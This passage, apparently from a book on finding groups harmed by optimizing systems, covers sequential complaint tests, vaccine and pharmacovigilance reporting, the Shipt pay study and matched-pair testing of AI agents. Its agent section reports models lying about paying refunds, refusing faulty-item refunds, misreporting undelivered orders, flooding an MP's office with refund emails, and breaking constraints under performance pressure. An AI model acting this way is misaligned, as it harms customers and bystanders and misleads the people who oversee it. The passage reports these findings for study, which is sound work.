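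Dai and colleagues describe two such tests. One works like a series of bets against H₀, starting with a stake of €1. A complaint from the group multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(1 − βμ⁰), and a complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − λβμ⁰. The bet size, λ, is between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts it using earlier complaints. If H₀ is true, these bets lose money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the stake ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore treat a stake of €20 as an alarm.

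The example for the carers uses β = 2 and a simplified version that always bets the maximum, λ = 1. Each complaint from a carer multiplies the stake by 1.84, and each complaint from another courier multiplies it by 0.84. After eight complaints from carers and nine from others, a €1 stake has grown to about €27, enough to raise an alarm in the first month.

The other test is a sequential form of the standard z-test. It raises an alarm when the group's complaints, among the first t, exceed

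tβμ⁰ + ½√(2.07 t ln(m(2 + log₂t)²/α))

Here m is the number of groups and α is the permitted error rate. The first term is the largest number of complaints expected under H₀, and the second is a margin for chance and repeated checks. With 17 complaints, at least 11 must come from carers, so the eight in the example are not enough. A quicker version replaces the ½ with √(βμ⁰(1 − βμ⁰)), which is usually smaller, but its error rate is only approximately right and it needs a minimum number of complaints before it can stop.

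A platform would want to test many groups, which raises the risk of a false discovery. Dai and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups. The stake in the betting test must then grow 200-fold for ten groups and 2,000-fold for 100. Reaching these higher thresholds takes relatively few extra complaints, because the stake tends to grow exponentially if a group is over-represented. If carers keep sending 47% of the complaints, the simplified test needs about 16 complaints with one group, 28 with ten and 40 with 100.

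Small groups are harder to detect. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, both tests tend to find the larger one first. Because λ cannot exceed 1, one complaint can at most double the stake, so a group needs at least five complaints to trigger an alarm at the 5% level, or 11 if the operator is testing 100 groups. The four couriers who have their children every other week and lose €200 each could all complain once without triggering an alarm, so someone has to read the complaints to find groups that small.

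### From over-representation to harm

A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it complains more readily. Dai and colleagues separate the two with the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, which is the share of people who report divided by the share who suffer harm. A group's own ratio is ρ_G. By Bayes' rule,

μ/μ⁰ = relative risk × ρ_G/ρ

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. So if ρ_G is at most b times ρ, a group that is over-represented by a factor of at least β has a relative risk of at least β/b. In one of their examples, no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b is 1.25. A group with 1.75 times its share of reports must then suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

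A second result gives a minimum for the group's rate of harm itself. Let γᵀ be the rate at which harmed members of the group complain, divided by the complaint rate of the whole population, and let γᶠ be the same ratio for unharmed members. If γᵀ is larger than γᶠ, the share of the group that suffers harm is at least

(β − γᶠ) / (γᵀ − γᶠ)

In the courier example, 1.72% of all couriers complain. Harmed carers complain at 10%, so γᵀ is about 5.8. If an unharmed carer would complain at 1%, like everyone else, γᶠ is about 0.58. An alarm at β = 2 would show that the ranking harmed at least 27% of the carers. The ranking actually harmed all of them, and the formula would give 100% if the complaints could establish β = 5.8. The platform would have to guess both γᵀ and γᶠ, because it cannot calculate them from complaints alone.

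The platform can rerun the test with a higher β on the same complaints without losing the error guarantee. Seventeen complaints are enough to show that carers send more than twice their share, but it would take about 26 to show that they send more than three times their share.

Both results apply only after an alarm. They protect against mistaking a group that complains often for a harmed one, but they cannot show that a group that rarely complains is unharmed. Its members may be content, unaware of the ranking or afraid to complain.

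### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues replayed two sets of records to see how soon their tests would have raised an alarm. One set came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers in the US. In early 2021, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analyses showed that young men had the highest risk.

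The replay used the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, 29 groups defined by age and sex, β = 2 and a total error rate of 10%. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The exact z-test flagged the same two groups after 69 and 530 reports respectively, and the approximate version after 34 and 256. With β = 3, the betting test flagged the men aged 18 to 29 after 80 reports instead of 61.

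The researchers already knew which side effect to look for when they ran the replay. They also had to estimate each group's size by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were that age by the share who were that sex. They chose β = 2, assuming that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the population's overall reporting rate. Under that assumption, an alarm shows only that the group's rate of harm is above zero.

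For mortgages, they had no complaints to replay, so they simulated some. They took real decisions from 2019 on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders, and counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. They then tested 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age, under three patterns of complaint. In the most favourable, 90% of refused applicants with healthy finances complained, falling to 10% of those in the worst financial position. In the least favourable, these percentages were reversed. In between, everyone whom a lender refused complained. The table gives the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings:

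| Who complains | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the group | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that lenders had treated worse, even when most complaints came from people whose refusals did not count as harmful. Such complaints made the test raise an alarm sooner, and at β = 1.8 the groups it identified had suffered somewhat less. The approximate z-test was faster but less reliable. In the least favourable pattern, the groups it identified had an average relative risk of 1.47 at β = 1.4, only 1.05 at β = 1.6, and 1.58 at β = 1.8.

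These results are better than the theory guarantees. In the least favourable pattern, the highest over-reporting factor for any group was 2.7, so an alarm at β = 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67. Because this bound is below 1, it doesn't establish that the group faces elevated risk, and an operator with different data might get worse results.

The method probably doesn't suit small workplaces, because a depot with 50 staff will never collect 400 complaints about its roster. The courier platform needs far fewer complaints, but only because carers are over-represented almost sixfold among its complainants, which requires them to complain ten times as often as their colleagues.

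### Who complains

Willingness to report varies widely between places. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* describes a study of reports about medicines that patients and their families sent directly to the agency between 2011 and 2015. A quarter of US counties sent fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, while another quarter sent more than 17.6. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety, adds that the researchers found no such reports from 19.5% of the 3,136 counties.

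Counties that reported more side effects had higher incomes, more white residents and more doctors, while those that reported fewer had more rural residents, more American Indian or Alaska Native residents and more people with limited English. The study compared counties, so it cannot show which people within a county did not report. It also cannot fully separate a reluctance to report from a lower rate of side effects, although it accounted for how many prescriptions each county's pharmacies dispensed.

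Reports of fallen trees allow a cleaner comparison, because several people can report the same tree. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used these repeat reports to measure reporting rates without knowing how many trees fell. The first report shows that a problem exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspection shows how quickly people in that area report problems. If 100 fallen trees draw 200 further reports over a combined 1,000 days between first report and inspection, the rate is 0.2 reports per tree per day, and the average delay before a first report is 1/0.2, or five days.

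The method was applied to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. It gave an average reporting delay for a typical hazard of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. Areas with more college graduates, higher incomes and more white residents tended to report faster. Chicago also had large gaps between areas, but they did not always match the same demographic differences.

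Counting recorded problems would have misled the city about where residents were slow to report, because areas with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded problems per tree. Reporting delays also added to slower service later on. The city typically dealt with the most dangerous problems within two days of their occurrence in Manhattan, but took 14 days in Queens.

Liu and colleagues warn that their method does not easily extend to private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat, because it needs independent witnesses. A courier's lost income is also private. But a platform could adapt the idea by using an event that affected every courier working at the time, such as an app failure on a Tuesday lunchtime. If 10% of those couriers reported the failure, but only 3% of the ones who never work evenings did, the second group probably under-reports other problems too. This would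 be a rough guide at best, since reporting a crash is easier than telling a company that you have nobody to look after your son.

Differences this large can make the test unreliable. If a group complains three times as readily as the average courier, its share of complaints must be more than three times its share of couriers before it indicates extra harm.

### What drug-safety monitoring learned

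Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and they treat a high count as a reason to investigate rather than a measure of risk. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system, AEMS, to replace VAERS and several other databases, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The FDA warns that AEMS contains duplicate and unverified reports, that a report does not establish what caused an event, and that users cannot calculate from the reports how often an event occurs.

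The usual obstacle is not knowing how many users each group has. *Post-Marketing Nutrivigilance of Red Yeast Rice-Containing Food Supplements* (2026) examined 145 reports that recorded the person's sex, of which 77% concerned women. This would suggest a higher risk for women if they made up half of the users, but not if they made up 77%. The researchers did not have the number of users by sex, so they drew no conclusion about risk.

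Publicity distorts counts as well. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2019) lists several common patterns. Reports about a drug often rise for two years after its launch and then fall (the Weber effect). They may increase after a side effect becomes known (the notoriety effect), and the increase can spread to similar drugs (the ripple effect). *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) adds legal cases, regulatory action and patient support programmes to the causes. Complaints to a courier platform will probably also rise after any new ranking, fair or not, and a newspaper article about one mother's lost evenings could bring in dozens more from carers within days. Those complaints may all be accurate, but an analyst cannot compare their number directly with counts from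 the weeks before the article.

People are also less likely to report an effect they do not connect with its cause. *Proportionate and disproportionate reporting of different infectious complications of disease modifying therapy* (2026) makes this point about unfamiliar complications of multiple sclerosis drugs. Similarly, a courier who does not know that the ranking changed has no reason to complain about it, and may blame a quiet month instead. The paper also explains that researchers call an unusually high count a "signal" instead of an "increased risk" because they do not know how closely reports follow the true risk.

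When researchers don't know how many people are in each group, they often compare the mix of reports instead of their number, a method called disproportionality analysis. Suppose six of the carers' eight complaints concern pay, compared with two of the nine from other couriers. The odds that a complaint concerns pay are 6 to 2 for carers and 2 to 7 for the others, so the reporting odds ratio is 3 ÷ 0.286, or 10.5. The platform can calculate this from the complaints alone.

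But an unrelated problem can hide the signal, which drug-safety researchers call masking. If a payroll error in the same month led 20 other couriers to complain about their pay, the ratio would drop to 0.95.

There is some evidence that such signals correspond to real risks. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (2024) describes a comparison of 15 pairs of drugs and side effects, in which the strength of the signal correlated with the relative risk from observational studies. The comparison does not show how many signals are false alarms, because the researchers had chosen pairs where the evidence was already strong enough for European regulators to act.

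### The Shipt workers' pay calculator

Workers can also collect evidence themselves, such as pay records, which avoid some of the weaknesses of complaints. Shipt, a US grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target, originally paid workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it began moving them to an unpublished formula, which it described as fairer. Many workers said they were earning less, and organizers started asking them for screenshots of their pay histories and copying the figures into a spreadsheet by hand.

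*Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the tool that took over this work. Workers texted their screenshots to a chatbot, and software read the figures. Workers could ask the chatbot what share of their orders the new formula covered and what the old formula would have paid. By October 2020 the tool had collected 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The researchers removed likely reading errors and workers with fewer than ten orders, then analysed the remaining 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

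Because Shipt's old pay formula was public, they could calculate what each order would have earned under it. A $50 order, for instance, would have paid $8.75. This amounts to counterfactual objective analysis of the same orders without access to Shipt's software.

Workers earned $0.57 more per order on average under the new formula, but 41% earned less than they would have under the old one, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same workers tended to lose week after week, which suggests that something about their work or circumstances put them at a disadvantage.

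Calacci and Pentland could not find out what it was. Besides pay records, they had only each worker's location, and they found no pattern by state. The tool measured individual losses well but did not collect information about workers' circumstances. Even one question, such as whether there were hours they could not work, would have given the researchers something to compare.

The 41% figure applies only to the volunteers, not to all of the roughly 200,000 workers Shipt had at the time. Organizers recruited the volunteers through social media and online forums for workers, and someone who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part than someone who had noticed a raise. The campaign's report, *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, also gives 41%, based on 213 workers, but it draws on the same project, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure. The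 comparison would also miss anyone who got fewer orders but whose pay per order did not fall.

### Turning complaints into action

In a later paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) ask what else is needed for such a test to lead to change. They propose that people report specific experiences with one system, that an administrator combine the reports over time, and that certain results commit the administrator to act.

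Many complaint systems lack the second and third parts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond. This can help individual customers. Academics had also found patterns across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that had resulted from them. VAERS, by contrast, existed to find side effects that appeared unusually often, and staff monitored it for them.

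Complaints sometimes combine through public anger. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after releasing it, when many users posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing their delusions. Boston's parents got their timetable withdrawn in a similar way. Both problems affected many people at once, and the ChatGPT examples were often funny enough to share. But eighty couriers who do not know one another are unlikely to attract that kind of attention.

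A complaint form can make up for some of this by asking for a reason. Answers chosen from a short list of circumstances, such as caregiving, health, transport, study or another job, are easy to count, but they can reveal only the groups that somebody thought to list. A free-text box can reveal others. A hospital system that Dai and colleagues studied let clinicians describe mistakes in notes written by an AI scribe, and the clinicians' comments showed the kinds of error that might endanger patients. If an analyst discovers a group by reading complaints, the test should use only later complaints, because the ones that suggested the group are bound to make it look over-represented.

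The population count also needs to define the group the same way the form does. If the form asks about "care that prevents evening work", a staff survey that counts parents of young children will give the wrong denominator. A rough count may still be enough. The randomized-response survey described earlier would put the number of carers between about 20 and 140. Even 140 carers would be only 14% of couriers, and their 47% of complaints would still be more than three times that share.

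If the platform cannot count carers, it can test a group it can count. The 200 couriers with no earlier evening bookings would send about 49% of the complaints, which is 2.5 times their share. But 128 of them gained from the ranking, and including them makes the test much slower. With the best fixed bet, it would take about 170 complaints, or ten months at 17 complaints a month, to show that the group sends more than twice its share.

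Few people will complain to a company that they think might punish them. Dai and colleagues cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as one model. Pilots and controllers report mistakes to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator, and NASA removes names before it shares the reports. A union could collect couriers' complaints in the same way, giving each courier a random code so that it can count repeat complaints once. As with a survey, managers should see only totals for fairly large groups.

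The optimizer should not have access to the complaints. If its objective penalized each complaint, the optimizer could improve its score by giving fewer slots to the couriers most likely to complain.

Finally, a named person has to be responsible for acting on an alarm, with a deadline and steps agreed in advance. At the courier platform, the manager who sets the ranking's weights could have two weeks to compare the group's pay before and after the change. The manager can get the records and alter the ranking, but can also ignore the result. An outside body can publish the result or take it to court, but it usually has less information and less secure funding. FairFare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, helped them organize and contributed to new legislation. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked Uber's payments, no longer exists. Sending each alarm to both the manager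 and the union would make it harder to ignore.

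## Testing AI agents that pursue an objective

Complaints arrive only after people have lost something, but an employer can look for harm before using an AI agent by testing it on simulated people. Varying the objective is harder than it was for the depot's planning software, because an agent's goal may be a single sentence, such as "fill the evening shifts as cheaply as you can", with no penalty to adjust. The analyst can still change the sentence and see who does worse.

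An agent may also pursue its goal in ways that nobody foresaw. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) describes six assistants that tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claim deadline. They could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered their emails. Over 15 simulated days, the assistant Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, including 50 to the office of a member of parliament. At five minutes each, those 50 emails would take more than four hours of staff time that other people also need. An analyst who had simulated only the passenger and the train company would have missed this burden.

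The same agent can also behave very differently from one run to the next, so one good run is weak evidence of how the next will go. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had language models operate a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run, but in its shortest run it treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived, failed to stock the machine and gave up after about 18 simulated days.

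### Building matched pairs

A paired test compares how an agent treats two simulated people who are alike except for one circumstance. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) uses this design to study how language models allocate hospital beds. Each case has two patients with the same severity and story, who differ only in an attribute such as nationality, religion or phone brand. The study also varies how fast patients arrive, how many beds there are and how many decisions an auditor can review. Varying scarcity is useful because an agent with plenty of beds never has to choose between the two patients.

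To look for an unlabelled group, the analyst would vary a situational constraint instead. Suppose a clinic wants an agent to fill cancelled appointments by messaging patients on its waiting list. The analyst invents two patients with the same condition, place on the list and free hours. One replies within five minutes, and the other replies after four hours because her employer bans phones on the factory floor. Other pairs could differ in the hours they are free or whether the clinic owes them a refund. The analyst knows everyone's circumstances, which real records often lack, but can test only those that somebody thought of.

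If both patients are in the same run, they compete for the same appointments, which exaggerates the gap between them. A cleaner test is to run the whole simulation once with the fast replier and once with the slow one, keeping the other patients and the cancellations the same. The analyst should also shuffle the order of the patients. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias towards whatever came first. *PriceBench* (2026) treats a similar bias as something a booking agent must overcome before anyone can measure its preferences.

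Testers can easily change more than one thing by accident. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) rewrites call transcripts to test software that grades call-centre staff. In one example, "monica" becomes "dmitri volkov", which changes the person's apparent sex and nationality and adds a surname. If the grade changed, nobody could tell which difference caused it. Similarly, a late reply often comes with an apology, so the clinic's two patients should send exactly the same text.

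Suppose the analyst runs the simulation 200 times with each patient, under each of three goals:

| Goal | Fast replier seen within a week | Slow replier seen within a week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fill cancelled appointments" | 78% | 63% | 15 points |
| "Fill cancelled appointments as quickly as possible" | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| "Fill cancelled appointments, and give each patient until the next morning to reply" | 74% | 71% | 3 points |

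With this many runs, each gap has a margin of error of about nine points. The first two gaps are therefore real, while the third could be zero or as large as 12 points. With only ten runs per patient, the margin for the 30-point gap would be about 40 points, so the analyst could easily miss that gap.

Some experiments confirm that a prompt's wording affects an agent's choices. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had agents choose between Amazon sellers. Telling the agent to value delivery time made it choose the faster seller in 69.3% of cases, up from 53.9%. Asking for fairness may have less effect. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), a model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns paid tasks to residents. Moral appeals made the results only modestly more equal and had weaker effects than direct incentives.

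The choice of model can matter even more. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated work scenarios. Each scenario had one version that demanded a result outright and another that only applied pressure through a performance target. Models broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0% to 62.8%, with most at 25% or higher.

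### Slow replies in Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents buy from agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

The customer's utility is F × V − P. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. P is the price, and V is twice the average price of the items. For a meal that costs $20 on average, V is $40. A restaurant that meets every requirement for $18 gives the customer a utility of $22, while one that charges $15 but lacks the parking she asked for gives her −$15. The formula doesn't include reply speed, and the researchers told the agents to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

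Agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). The order of search results made little difference to the leading models. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were accepting the first adequate offer instead of comparing several.

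An agent that messages ten nurses about a shift and gives it to the first one who accepts would put a nurse who can't check her phone until her break at the same disadvantage. The experiment did not test this because its sellers were software. Its models are also now more than a year old.

Agents also did worse with more options. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. An agent could therefore pass a paired test with five simulated patients and still neglect people on a waiting list of 500.

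Training can stop an agent from taking early offers. In transcripts from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained selling agent stuck with an early bid. The trained version ignored the opening bids, asked for $34.99 and spent its remaining messages on the buyer whose bid then jumped. The trained behaviour helps slow bidders but favours whoever can pay most, so an analyst who fixes one gap should rerun the tests on the other pairs.

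### Refunds in Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for one year. The prompt says the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand refunds. Each refund lowers the final balance, but the customer's loss doesn't affect the score. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price among the things that affect sales, but not how the model treated earlier customers. The model may therefore lose no money by refusing a refund, whereas a real shop would risk its reputation.

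Models given this goal have treated customers in opposite ways. Claude Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid every request. GPT-5.5 earned more when the two ran competing machines, but when each ran a machine alone, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524. The models differed in other ways, such as how honestly they negotiated with suppliers, so neither comparison shows how much the refunds cost.

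Behaviour also changes between versions of a model. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about paying refunds, but Opus 4.8 did not. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then found that Opus 5.5 refused refunds and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. A company that judges an agent safe would have to test it again after every update.

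These results compare models, so they don't show whether some customers fare worse than others with the same agent. Matched pairs could show this. For example, two customers could report the same faulty drink, one writing once and the other sending four reminders.

Written refund rules help, but they can create their own gaps. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), the prompt for a simulated complaints agent allows refunds when the company did not deliver what it promised, and compensation up to the amount the customer claims. The agent may promise only what the record supports. A customer who paid a neighbour in cash to watch her children during a delay has no receipt, so she may get less than someone with the same loss who can document it.

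### Rewarding an agent for what others can still do

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to that reward. When the program finishes its task, it receives

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Here r₁ is the reward for the program's own task, and s′ is the state the program leaves the world in. V(s′) estimates how well someone with particular aims could do from there, and P(V) is the probability of those aims. The discount γ reduces the value of later rewards. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the program's own task and other people count, respectively.

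Alamdari and colleagues also replace the average with the worst result across all possible sets of aims, or count people's losses from the starting state but not their gains. If V is weekly pay, the evening reward for the thousand couriers scores higher than the old ranking on the average but lower on both alternatives. The worst-case version, like distributionally robust optimization, doesn't require anyone to identify the carers, but one far-fetched set of aims could block every change.

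Protecting one person can make another worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which a program, Alice and Bob must all reach the same exit. Each loses one point per step, and Alice loses 20 points whenever someone walks on her flowers. If the program gives Alice no weight, it walks through her garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, each trampling counts as 200 points, so the program gives up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob has to take the long way too. The paper also suggests giving more weight to whoever is worse off.

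These experiments use small grid worlds in which other people follow fixed habits. An employer that rents a finished language model usually cannot retrain it with a new reward, but it could use the same formulas to score the results of a paired test.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures harm to bystanders without guessing their aims, by calculating how much a bystander's actions still determine what happens next. In one example, an assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves colleagues with fewer choices. Suppose a colleague is equally likely to ask for any of four meeting times and always gets the one she asks for. Her choice then carries two bits of information about the result. If the assistant has already taken three of the times, she gets the fourth whatever she asks for, and her choice carries zero bits.

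Yang and colleagues compare this measure under a trained assistant and under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, assistants trained to help one user reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grid worlds. Changing the assistant's objective changed the rate greatly, even on the same layouts. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, which suggests that a better objective can help the user with less harm to others.

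However, the measure can miss the people with the least freedom. A carer who is free only at noon always asks for noon, so her request carries zero bits of information both before and after the assistant takes the noon slot. A paired test would catch this loss by checking whether she got her meeting.

### Agents in real businesses

None of these experiments measured what an agent did to real customers or workers. Agents already run some real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with more than 500 users. The company monitored the machines for problems such as scamming customers. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes an agent with a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start their own businesses. One business had made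 two sales of funeral programmes and lost $503. None of these projects appears to have published a comparison of how people in different circumstances fared. The Meta plaintiffs allege this kind of harm to employees who took leave, but no court has yet tested the claim.

Simulations cannot fill this gap. Like replays of old cases, they can miss how people react. For example, a real patient who has missed three offers may stop reading the messages. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the people are simulated.

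Operators could collect much of the missing evidence from ordinary logs. For each offer, the clinic's agent could record when it sent the message, when the patient answered and when it gave the appointment to someone else. The clinic could then count the patients who accepted an appointment that was already gone, and phone them to ask why they had needed longer to answer.

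## Confirming a finding and repairing the objective

A group that a search finds may have lost money only by chance, or for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. An operator that doesn't rule out both explanations may change its objective for no benefit, or fix the wrong part of it.

### Allowing for the number of groups tried

The search of the courier data picked out the 200 couriers with no earlier evening bookings. They lost €24.72 a week on average while the other 800 gained €10.98, a gap of €35.70. Real pay also rises and falls for ordinary reasons, so suppose that individual weekly changes have a standard deviation of €100. The standard error of the gap, which is how far it would typically stray by chance, is then

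€100 × √(1/200 + 1/800) ≈ €7.91

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z-score of about 4.5. If an analyst had tested only this group, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

But the program tried many groups. Among 10,000 unrelated groups of 200 couriers that had lost nothing, the unluckiest would typically trail everyone else by about €30. The Bonferroni correction, which the tests on complaints also used, allows for this by raising the threshold:

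| Descriptions tried | Threshold for the z-score | Does 4.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | No, narrowly |
| 4.5 million (any three of 300 conditions) | 5.71 | No |

The analyst should count every description the program could have returned, including those that beam search skipped, because slightly different data could have led the search to test them. The correction is stricter than necessary when descriptions overlap, as "no evening bookings" and "no evening bookings AND rides a bicycle" do. Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle the pay changes randomly among the couriers and rerun the whole search, repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled searches find a group as extreme, the original finding passes. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) recommends a related simulation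 for clinical trials to estimate how often a search will report any subgroup.

### Searching one half and testing the other

Splitting the data avoids having to count how many descriptions the search tried. The analyst randomly divides the couriers into two halves, searches the first, and tests the best description in the second. Each half has about 100 couriers with no evening bookings and 400 others, so the standard error rises to €11.18 and the same gap gives a z-score of about 3.2. The analyst tests only one description in the second half, so the threshold is 1.96 whether the search tried 10,000 descriptions or 4.5 million.

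*Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) points out that splitting needs no assumptions about the data but makes groups harder to discover. With 10,000 harmless descriptions of the same size, about seven would look worse than the real group in the first half by chance. The analyst could test the worst 20 in the second half, but the threshold there would then rise to 3.02. A real gap of €35.70 would pass that test a little over half the time, compared with about nine times in ten if it were the only one tested.

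*SubROC* (2025), a method for finding groups that a prediction model serves badly, also splits the data. It compares each group's score with the scores of 1,000 random groups of the same size from the second part. By default it limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported groups that are false findings, but users can choose the Bonferroni correction instead. The default suits an employer who will follow up with a phone call, because one false lead in 20 wastes little time.

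The second half also gives a fairer estimate of the loss. A search picks a group because its result is extreme, and part of an extreme result is usually luck (the winner's curse). But random splitting cannot rule out that the loss came from an event that affected both halves, such as a flood that closed one district for a week. Testing the same description on data from a later month would help rule that out.

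### Testing whether the optimizer caused the loss

The clearest test is to switch off the suspect part of the objective for a random share of people. Deliveroo could have exempted a random half of its riders from its late-cancellation penalty and compared their bookings with the other riders'.

A reward is harder to switch off. Setting the evening weight to zero for one carer changes nothing, because she earns no evening points and her rivals keep theirs. The platform could instead credit her with an average evening score. If it did this for a random 100 of the 200 couriers with no earlier evening bookings, it might expect them to earn about €25 a week more than the other 100. With a standard deviation of €100, one week's data would give a z-score of only about 1.8, so the trial would have to run for several weeks. The platform could then use a randomization test, which *Adaptive sample splitting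 for randomization tests* (2025) develops for subgroups. It would simulate thousands of random reassignments of the credit and count how often the difference was at least as large as the observed one.

This trial would somewhat exaggerate the effect because couriers compete for slots. The platform could instead remove the reward across a whole city. Suppose it removes the reward in city A in March but keeps it in city B, and average pay among couriers with no earlier evening bookings then rises by €33 in A and €8 in B. The estimated effect of removing the reward is €33 − €8 = €25. This difference-in-differences calculation assumes that pay in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which the platform can partly check by comparing how pay changed in each city in earlier months.

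Removing the reward in more cities on different dates makes a local event less likely to explain the result. Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez (2026), in *Fair Workweek laws in the US*, used this approach to study scheduling laws that took effect in five places between 2017 and 2021. They compared each place before and after its law took effect with places that never had such a law, then averaged the five results. Chicago's law began early in the pandemic, and covered workers there reported slightly more cancelled shifts. It would have been hard to separate the law's effect from the pandemic's using Chicago alone.

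### Finding out what the members have in common

An experiment can confirm that the ranking cost a group money without showing why. The recorded feature that describes a group may only correlate with the real cause. For example, most couriers with no evening bookings were not carers.

Interviewers should talk to couriers who lost money and to couriers with similar records who didn't. Having children explains little if eight of the ten who lost money have them and so do seven of the ten who didn't. The difference may be whether anyone else is at home at eight in the evening. An open question such as "What changed for you last month?" lets couriers give a reason nobody expected, which the interviewer can then ask new couriers about.

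Interviews can also show that the optimizer is the wrong thing to repair. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Gap, the US clothing retailer, for which researchers interviewed store managers every two weeks. Changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours, although they were commonly believed to be the reason schedules changed. Managers blamed headquarters for much of the rest, citing late changes to promotions, visits by executives and inaccurate shipping forecasts. One manager expected 250 boxes and got 11. A new penalty in the scheduling software would not have corrected the shipping forecasts.

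### Acting before the evidence is complete

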